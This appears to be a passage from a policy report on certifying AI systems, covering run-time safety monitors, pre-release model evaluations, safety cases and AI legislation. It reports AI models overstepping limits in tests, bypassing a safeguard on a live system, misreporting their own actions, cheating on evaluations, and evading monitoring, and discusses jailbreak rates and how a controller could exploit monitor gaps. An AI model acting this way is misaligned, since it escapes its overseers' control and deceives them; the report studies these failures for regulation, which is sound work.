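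Pilots can turn off the F-16's safety system or interrupt a recovery. The system also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. These exceptions are reasonable when the pilot wants to survive, but an AI that wanted to crash the aircraft could use any of them. A mandate meant for containment would have to prevent the AI from turning the system off and protect landings in some other way. The F-16's record is therefore good evidence that a simple monitor can correct an occasional lapse, but weaker evidence that it could contain a controller that looks for gaps in the protection.

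A monitor can also fail together with the machine it protects. *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea* (Cohen, 2024) reports that an F-16 crashed in a field after losing part of its electrical power. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the failure began 11 seconds after take-off and in less than 30 seconds had disabled the navigation system and Auto GCAS. When the monitor fails, it is reasonable to leave a trained pilot in control, but an unverified AI should lose control to the backup. The backup therefore needs its own power supply and sensors.

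Adding a monitor to old equipment can take years. *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* (Chin, 2026) reports that Taiwan still had 139 upgraded F-16s without Auto GCAS when one of its F-16 pilots went missing in January 2026. An air force general said part of the difficulty was making a digital system work in aircraft whose basic design is analogue. Power companies with old substations could have similar trouble.

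### Which functions suit the design

Braking and ground avoidance suit run-time assurance because a few measurements, such as speed and distance, show whether the machine is in danger. In both cases, the machine also has a known safe state and enough time to reach it. A car can stop, and an aircraft can circle at a safe height.

The learned relay only partly suits the design. Its manufacturer could install the simple threshold program from the previous section as a backup, so that the breaker opens after four high readings even if the network does nothing. The backup would limit the damage if the network failed to trip the breaker, so the grid operator could benefit from a network that detects some faults earlier without having to prove the network safe.

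False trips are harder to prevent because the relay has no single safe state. An open breaker protects the transformer but cuts off customers. The monitor could block any trip while the current looks normal. But near solar farms, where fault currents are weak, it would sometimes block the network in the cases where the network does better than the threshold program. The manufacturer would have to give up some of the network's advantage or accept some of its false trips.

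Commands that are each safe on their own can also cause harm in combination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work mostly concerned the vehicle's immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions, rather than whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission. A car could avoid every obstacle and still drive somewhere it should never enter. On the grid, an AI could open one breaker after another, each within its limits, until a town lost power. Preventing this would take a monitor with a model of the whole network, which is much harder to verify than one that watches a single line.

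This approach does not suit AI that produces open-ended text, because no simple measurement separates safe advice from dangerous advice. The control-room chatbot might recommend opening a particular breaker, which could be correct now but cause a blackout when another line is out for repair. To judge that advice, a monitor would need to understand the grid as well as the chatbot does. A second AI could do this, but it would be untestable too.

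Code has a similar problem, since no checker can recognise every safe program. For both advice and code, putting the monitor at the breaker is more practical, because it can then check each physical action without judging the text or program that led to it.

### When a person follows the AI's advice

A monitor at the breaker works just as well when a person sends the command. If an engineer acts on bad advice from the chatbot, the monitor blocks the command just as it would if an AI had sent it. Auto GCAS similarly works regardless of why a pilot is diving.

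The danger is greater when the person has authority over the monitor itself. An engineer can usually change a relay's trip threshold, install new software or switch protection off for maintenance. A chatbot that persuades the engineer to raise the threshold too far changes what the relay does without having access to it.

Companies often present the engineer as the safeguard against bad advice. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers of assisted systems assume a human operator will ensure safety, but that the operator can't deal with everything the developers missed. ASTM's example of a ground-avoidance system treats even a licensed pilot as an unverified function, because a licence doesn't fully cover the ways people fail. An engineer reading a chatbot's advice should also be treated as an unverified function.

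Research on trust in automation supports this caution. Hobbs and colleagues cite findings that people initially assume machines are perfect and lose trust quickly once they see errors. A control-room engineer may therefore rely too much on a new chatbot until it makes an obvious mistake. Many of its mistakes won't be obvious, because after a fault the engineer rarely learns what would have happened with different advice. These findings don't show how often engineers would follow bad advice during an emergency. To measure that, a regulator would need trials in which the chatbot is sometimes wrong and the engineers don't know when.

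Warning people to be careful is a weak remedy, especially when they have two minutes to isolate a fault, so it would be better to limit what they are authorized to change. The certified program could reject any threshold above what the transformer can withstand, whoever enters it. For changes within that range, the operator could require a second engineer to calculate the setting without seeing the AI's answer. Both measures slow urgent changes, which is a drawback if the grid has changed and the old limit is wrong.

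### When an AI writes the certified software

AI can also influence a certified system by writing its code. ASTM's standard classifies functions by the assurance process they have been through, regardless of who wrote them. AI-written code that has not been through an accepted process counts as unverified and must run behind a monitor. The same code could become part of the monitor if it met the required level of assurance.

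Under DO-178C, assessors also judge airborne software mainly by the evidence for it, so an AI-written program needs the same tracing, tests and independent checking as one written by a person. If an AI tool replaces one of the required steps and nobody verifies its output, the developer must qualify the tool. Qualifying a large language model would be very hard, so developers have a strong reason to keep checking the code it writes.

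A threshold program doesn't use machine learning when it runs, so the EU's Machinery Regulation probably wouldn't require a notified body to assess it solely because an AI wrote it.

There is good reason to treat AI-written code differently from a neural network. Locherer and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering links each requirement to a particular part of the system. This is difficult with a neural network, but an engineer can still do it for an ordinary program, even one written by AI.

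This defence weakens as AI does more of the surrounding work. An AI that misunderstands how solar farms affect a fault could write the same mistake into the specification, the program and the tests, and the program would pass every check. A malicious AI could do this deliberately. Having a different AI write the tests may help, but both could make the same mistake. A mandate could require engineers to write the specification and choose the test faults without seeing the AI's program. Engineers can do this for a relay whose correct behaviour can be described in a few pages, but doing it for a monitor that covers a whole grid would be much harder.

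## Testing general-purpose AI models before release

A certificate for a protection relay can state the currents and voltages the relay will be exposed to, but nobody can write such a statement for a general chat model. Customers use it for letters, computer code, medical questions and anything else they think of, and they can connect it to tools its developer has never seen. Because the model has no defined operational domain, a tester cannot estimate its failure rate by randomly sampling its uses.

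Safety engineers have also traditionally assumed that a design stays fixed after approval. But when a company builds a product on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

Evaluators therefore test for narrower things: whether a model has dangerous capabilities, whether its safeguards resist deliberate misuse, and how it behaves when acting on its own. They typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that such results are hard to apply outside the test settings.

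### Dangerous capabilities

Some of the most detailed results on how well AI models can hack come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Its 95 short tasks each test a single skill, such as finding flaws in software. In its cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks containing vulnerabilities, a model must plan and carry out a whole attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version completed it in six of ten attempts. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding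 past earlier projections*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company-network attack in three of ten attempts. However, GPT-5.5 scored higher on the hardest short tasks, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A regulator who used only the short tasks would therefore have ranked GPT-5.5 first, although ten attempts are too few to be sure which model is better at complete attacks.

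One success is strong evidence that a model has an ability, at least in a laboratory. AISI cautions that its results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems. A model's failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try. AISI found that raising an AI agent's computing limit changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A developer could therefore make a model look safer, without falsifying anything, by testing it with a low limit. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts.

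Tests of biological knowledge have a different weakness, which is that a model that answers questions well may not be much help to someone in a laboratory. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, and AISI reports that leading models now far exceed that score. Because of this weakness, AISI also measured how much a model helps a person. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This result is more useful to a regulator than a quiz score, but it doesn't show how many people would try to recreate a virus or how many would get beyond writing the protocol.

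### The "Critical" designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's own rules for models that show dangerous capabilities. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

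On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file.

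The designation did not bar OpenAI from releasing Astra, but the company delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this type of rule, under which a developer must delay a model that has a certain capability unless certain safeguards are in place.

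A mandate could use the same if-then form. The "if" half would be easier to enforce, because a working attack on a protected browser is hard to dispute. The "then" half sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI itself had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

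### Resistance to misuse

OpenAI's evidence for those safeguards included a set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that OpenAI improved the model's training, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may have more than an 8.5% chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

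In addition to the model's own refusals, OpenAI uses separate programs to look for dangerous requests and answers, and staff investigate suspicious accounts. A certifier would need to test all these safeguards together, against the latest attacks. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work across many requests, including against the best-defended systems.

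Refusal rates also depend on a request's exact wording, which ought not to matter. Levy and Perl cite a finding that small changes shift refusal rates by 5 to 20 percent. If those are percentage points, a model that refuses 91.5% of dangerous requests in a test could refuse only 71.5% when they are worded slightly differently, which would more than triple the share it answers. A certifier should therefore write many versions of each request, keep them secret and report the worst result as well as the average.

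A user can also keep rephrasing a request that the model has refused. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may therefore be misleading. Testing whole conversations is better, but there are far more possible conversations than prompts.

This testing helps little once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because users can then retrain the model. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that researchers removed a model's safeguards with a few training examples, and that this can cost as little as $200. AISI found that two recent models with published parameters were only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. A pre-release requirement that relied on models refusing harmful requests would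 therefore give defenders a few months unless it also covered models with published parameters.

### Behaviour when a model acts on its own

A model can take unauthorized actions even without a malicious user. To test for this, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark. Astra never tried to reach them. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developers' intentions.

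Later that month, AISI announced that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

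Both sets of results can be correct. Astra may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning a general rule about staying within its task, and its greater skill may let it complete attacks that Sol would have abandoned. It may also behave better when it recognises a test. A certifier would have approved Astra on this point after running only OpenAI's test, but rejected it after running only AISI's.

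Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which monitors flagged 34 serious incidents for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. In one incident, Astra changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. Astra's rate was about one incident in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a model that performed a million such tasks a day would cause more than 600 serious incidents. Socket warns that this rate, which applies only to that mix of tasks, does not show how reliably Astra would stay within its limits elsewhere.

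### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results like these. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also did worse at asking the user's permission before pushing ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

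No law required OpenAI to run these tests or to act on them. The decision shows that a developer can find such a fault before release and give up a product because of it, but it is weaker evidence that voluntary testing would stop a more profitable model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company has more reason to withhold a product that misleads its customers than one that serves them well but endangers other people.

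The tests compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so the effective pass mark was roughly "no worse than the last model". Such a comparison is easy to apply but doesn't show whether the last model was safe enough. Under a similar rule, relay makers could keep selling a poor design indefinitely by making each new version slightly better.

### How a safety case works

Developers can combine these results into a safety case, which is a structured argument. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects the two.

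Suppose a developer claims that releasing its model will not seriously help people attack electricity substations. It could argue that the model lacks the ability to provide such help. It would then have to show that the tests cover the skills an attacker needs, that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, and that the model still failed. The developer can't make this argument about a model that completes the Cooling Tower test, because the last claim would be false. It could instead argue that safeguards prevent the harm, using evidence from jailbreak tests and monitoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists another common argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

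A reviewer checks whether each piece of evidence is genuine, whether it supports the developer's claim, and what the developer has left out. If the claim is "the model refuses to help attackers" and all the evidence comes from single prompts, the reviewer should reject that step until the developer has tested longer conversations. The case must also name the model version and the tools the model may use, and the developer must revise the case when either changes.

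OpenAI has proposed applying this approach to training as well. On 29 September 2026, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover training the model to behave as intended, keeping it inside a sealed test environment, and monitoring it with a system that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

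OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them. Still, reviewing training makes sense for a model that might break out of its test environment, because a check at release would come too late.

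### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, whose work on systems safety influenced Tegmark and Omohundro, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and dismiss evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

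The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after contractors and officials had completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractors and officials had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. But he concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

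Defenders of safety cases cite the second finding in reply. They add that any assessment by a developer is open to the same bias, and that critics can at least challenge specific steps in a written argument. Some would require the developer to list and answer every known reason for doubting each claim.

This reply works only if the critic is independent and can examine the system. For example, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research found several weaknesses. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A safety case that cited the monitoring as evidence would have been wrong on that point, however well organised it was. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed the weaknesses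 affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

### Abilities that appear later and tests that wear out

A capability result can be out of date soon after the test, because people find new ways to use a model. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) notes that users have drawn new abilities out of released models with better prompts and with scaffolding, which is extra software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It concludes that tests before release may greatly underestimate what a model can do. Developers also keep training models after naming them. One checkpoint, or saved stage of training, of Mythos Preview failed to solve Cooling Tower and a later one solved it (Security Boulevard, *Beyond Moore's Law*, 2026), so a certificate for "Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions.

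During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not captured, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in use. It concluded that tests should match the kinds and lengths of task a model is given in real use. This is the same requirement the statisticians set, and a developer can meet it only after some people have started using the model. That is an argument for releasing a model in stages, with a new decision at each stage.

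Tests also become less useful as models improve. Once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark could not have shown whether the next model was more dangerous. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the length doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in two years. A law that named a particular benchmark would need updating more often than most legislatures could manage.

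OpenAI has suggested a measure that might last longer. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it wants to set capability thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each threshold. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

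### What pass mark the tests could support

Regulators cannot copy a pass mark from AI developers' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

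Current tests cannot show that a general-purpose model will cause grave harm at less than a given rate per use, but they could support a rule for refusing release. Under such a rule, a model that had shown a listed capability, such as completing an attack on an industrial control system, would need stronger safeguards. The certifier would refuse the model if a skilled team got past those safeguards within a fixed time and budget. Because the result depends on the team's effort, the law should set the time and budget and raise them as attackers' tools improve.

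The certifier could set a maximum rate of misbehaviour. If a model completed 3,000 varied simulated tasks without attacking a system outside its assignment, the result would support, at 95% confidence, a rate below one in 1,000 for similar tasks. Astra would have failed by a wide margin in AISI's simulation, which tested it without its cyber safeguards. The certifier would need to repeat the test with the safeguards on, because customers receive the model that way.

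A model that passed would be fit for general release but not for use in a grid control room. To use it there, the grid operator would have to specify which faults and decisions the model may advise on, and test it on those. The model would then have an operational domain, and the certifier could count its errors as it would for any other system.

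## Choosing who tests and what the law demands

A government agency, a private testing company or the developer could test an AI system. The law also has to settle what happens when a system fails. California, New York and Illinois mostly leave that to the developer, which must assess its models and publish the results but may still release a model that did badly. Such a law can produce useful information, but on its own it does not keep a failed model out of use.

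### Four ways to assign the testing

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | Who can refuse | What follows a refusal or a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State approval agency | The developer, by the agency's rules, and sometimes the agency too | The developer pays for its tests; fees or taxes pay for the review | The agency | The product stays off the market |
| Designated private body | A body that the state has authorised | The developer | The body | The developer may not sell the product |
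| Licensed auditor | The developer, while the auditor checks its work | The developer | Usually nobody | The auditor recommends changes, and an official may act |
| Developer alone | The developer | The developer | The developer | Whatever the law or the company's own policy provides |

Medicines come under the first arrangement, and the EU's notified bodies are an example of the second. American lawmakers have recently favoured auditors. The developer pays for most of the work in all four arrangements, so they differ mainly in who can refuse approval.

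Under the AI Act, a notified body must examine some high-risk systems, such as many medical devices that use AI, but the provider of a system for critical infrastructure carries out the conformity assessment itself. The manufacturer of a learned relay would therefore run the tests, judge the results and sign the declaration that the relay complies. It could not lawfully sell a relay that it found did not comply, but it would have a commercial interest in finding that the relay complied. National authorities can inspect the relay later and order it off the market, though by then it may already be installed in hundreds of substations.

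Illinois has the opposite weakness, because its auditors must be independent of the developer but an unfavorable audit doesn't stop a release. Containment requires both an independent tester and a law that blocks the release of systems that fail, and only the first two arrangements normally provide both.

### How approval regulation works

People who propose "an FDA for AI" mean the first arrangement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call its method approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take it. A relay that its own manufacturer assesses is not under approval regulation, because no regulator sees the results first.

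A drug company first tests a new molecule on animals. It then checks for toxicity in healthy volunteers, and for safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator follows these trials roughly as they happen. At the end, the company submits a large file of evidence, and the regulator approves or refuses the drug. After approval, the regulator can still demand more trials, change the label or remove the drug from sale.

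The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have collected on its own, so the company tests more. The company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because most of its profit comes from its newest products and it will soon need approval for the next one. This incentive could work well on AI developers, who release new models more often than drug companies release new drugs.

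Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make the method work for medicines. The product is a particular molecule, and the regulator knows which firms are developing one. The main dangers are familiar, and researchers can measure how often they occur. A company would find it hard to run trials in secret, or to sell an unapproved drug widely, since insurers pay only for recognised treatments. The firms are also few enough for the regulator to watch.

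A protection relay meets nearly all these conditions, although Carpenter and Ezell do not discuss relays. The product is one version of the software on one device. A relay's two main failures, missing a fault and tripping without cause, are well known and easy to count. A grid operator buys relays from identifiable manufacturers and records where it installs them.

### Where general-purpose models fit badly

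A model is harder to define as a fixed product than a molecule is, because a company can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The regulator must decide which of these changes create a new product. Requiring approval for every small change will make developers wait to fix minor faults, but requiring it for only a few may let one approval cover very different systems, as with the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

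A rejected drug usually goes unused and harms nobody, but a developer can keep using a rejected model internally, and thieves can copy it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs or data centres. That would bring the mandate close to the research review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, and regulators would have to judge a system before anyone could test it.

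The company that deploys a model may not have built it. A firm that sells a control-room chatbot can remove safeguards or add tools, so a regulator has good reason to examine its product separately. But the firm may lack the money for thorough testing, and the model's developer may refuse to tell it how the model was trained.

Carpenter and Ezell regard measuring risk as one of the two greatest obstacles, along with enforcement. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have decades of data on it. Nobody can yet assign probabilities to many of the possible AI disasters, and the list of them may be incomplete. Testers tend to examine the scenarios they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

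This objection has become somewhat weaker since 2024 because evaluators can now measure several dangerous abilities directly. A regulator could refuse to approve a model on that evidence without knowing the probability of a disaster, though it still could not say how much harm a release would do.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. From 1906 the US government could remove dangerous medicines from sale, but it gained a general power to review new drugs in advance only in the 1930s and did not require proof that they worked until 1962. Better statistics and clinical trials made the stricter rules practical. Regulators could similarly use today's AI disclosure laws to learn which tests are worth requiring. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might happen before regulators have learned this, and that society might not recover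 from them.

### Certification that lowers liability

A government can also encourage certification without requiring it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe but would have no power to ban uncertified ones. Certification would instead affect the legal liability of the people who made, sold or operated a system that hurt someone.

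If the system had a certificate, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning somebody failed to take reasonable care. If it had none, the companies involved would be strictly liable and would have to pay even if they had been careful. They would also be jointly liable, so the victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

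To get a certificate, the developer would test the system under the agency's rules and hand over the complete source code and the test results. The agency would then run its own tests. It could certify a system for certain settings only and offer a faster procedure for new versions. If a case reached court, the judge would first decide whether the system still matched the certified version. Companies that had modified it would lose their protection.

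Scherer also wanted to let developers test uncertified systems without facing strict liability, as long as they did so in a closed environment. The agency might exclude tests on networked computers, or on robots that could handle physical objects, from this exemption. This part of the 2016 scheme looks well judged after the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an evaluation.

The scheme would probably work well for relays. A grid operator would hesitate to install an uncertified relay if it might have to pay for every burnt transformer and every factory that lost power, and insurers would hesitate to cover an operator that did. Nobody would need to inspect each substation, because buyers would have their own reasons to ask for a certificate.

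Liability would work much less well for disasters that cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so it would be worth spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But the company cannot lose more than its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year, and liability alone gives it no reason to spend more than that. For certified systems, Scherer would have the agency run a fund to pay victims if the companies went bankrupt. This would help victims but not make companies more careful.

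Certification could also weaken the incentive to improve. The manufacturer of an uncertified relay pays for every failure, so it saves money each time it prevents one. Once the relay is certified, the manufacturer pays only for failures due to negligence, so it has less reason to exceed the standard. The agency would have to keep raising the standard to compensate.

Scherer accepted that a stricter system, like the one for medicines, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk. His own scheme is mild regulation for ordinary harms. It never blocks a release, so it cannot contain a system whose developer is willing to take the risk.

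### Which laws can stop a release

| Measure | Status | Who tests | Does a failed test block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The provider, or a notified body for some systems | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | The provider; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Not automatically; the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model |
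| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | The developer | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | The developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | The developer; an auditor checks compliance | No |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill; went to committee in July 2026 | The developer; a licensed body assesses the largest | Only through an emergency order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Bill from September 2025 | A programme in the US Department of Energy | Unclear; probably not |
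| California SB 813 | Bill from 2025 | Private bodies that the state designates | No; a certificate would help the developer in court |
| California AB 1405 | Bill from 2025 | Sets no test; would register AI auditors | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary; September 2026 | The companies, with an outside auditor | No |
| US government testing agreements | Voluntary; first signed in 2024 | A government institute | No |

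Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems clearly prevent a provider from selling a system that fails, and they do not apply yet.

The three American state laws follow a common pattern. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as requiring developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law relies on companies' technical knowledge by letting them design their own safeguards, and it gives the government some power to check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later laws. This is sensible, but a developer can satisfy the disclosure duty by publishing an accurate account of a dangerous model.

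Illinois also requires an annual audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. According to the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and an edited copy of the report within 30 days.

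None of this requires the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough. A developer with weak standards could get a perfect audit by following them exactly. The law forbids large developers to operate a model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, according to the National Law Review, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company making $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the rule applies.

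The Illinois law could block a release indirectly, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company's framework promises to withhold any model that fails a certain test, releasing such a model would break the law. The company could avoid a violation by leaving that promise out of its framework, or by changing the framework before the release and publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days.

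### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving the US government a veto over general-purpose models. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

The bill has three levels of requirements. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it. Developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need an annual audit like the one in Illinois. For the largest, with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, a licensed body called an independent verification organisation would assess whether their precautions were good enough. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, because a developer could follow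 its own rules fully and still get a bad assessment.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is vague because the bill specifies no failure rate and no method for weighing benefits against risk, so one verifier could approve a model that another would reject. A model expected to bring new medicines and cheaper energy might also pass despite a risk that most people would refuse to accept.

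After a bad assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven days to state whether the plan was adequate. The model could remain in use throughout. The verifier would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours, only if it believed that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use is valuable because it covers rejected models that never leave the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, or $900 million for ignoring a final order for its full term.

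At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order, whereas Russell wanted the burden of proof on the provider. The difference matters most when the evidence is too poor to tell whether a model is dangerous. An approval agency would then keep the model off the market, while the FRONTIER Act would let it stay on the market.

The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Aguirre expects a computing threshold would need to fall over time. A small, efficient model could become as dangerous as today's largest ones without ever being covered by the bill.

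The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. It targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But it would preserve state rules on how people deploy and use AI, so a state could probably still forbid its grid operators to install uncertified relays. Cities in Illinois have less freedom because the law there reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

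### Other bills and voluntary agreements

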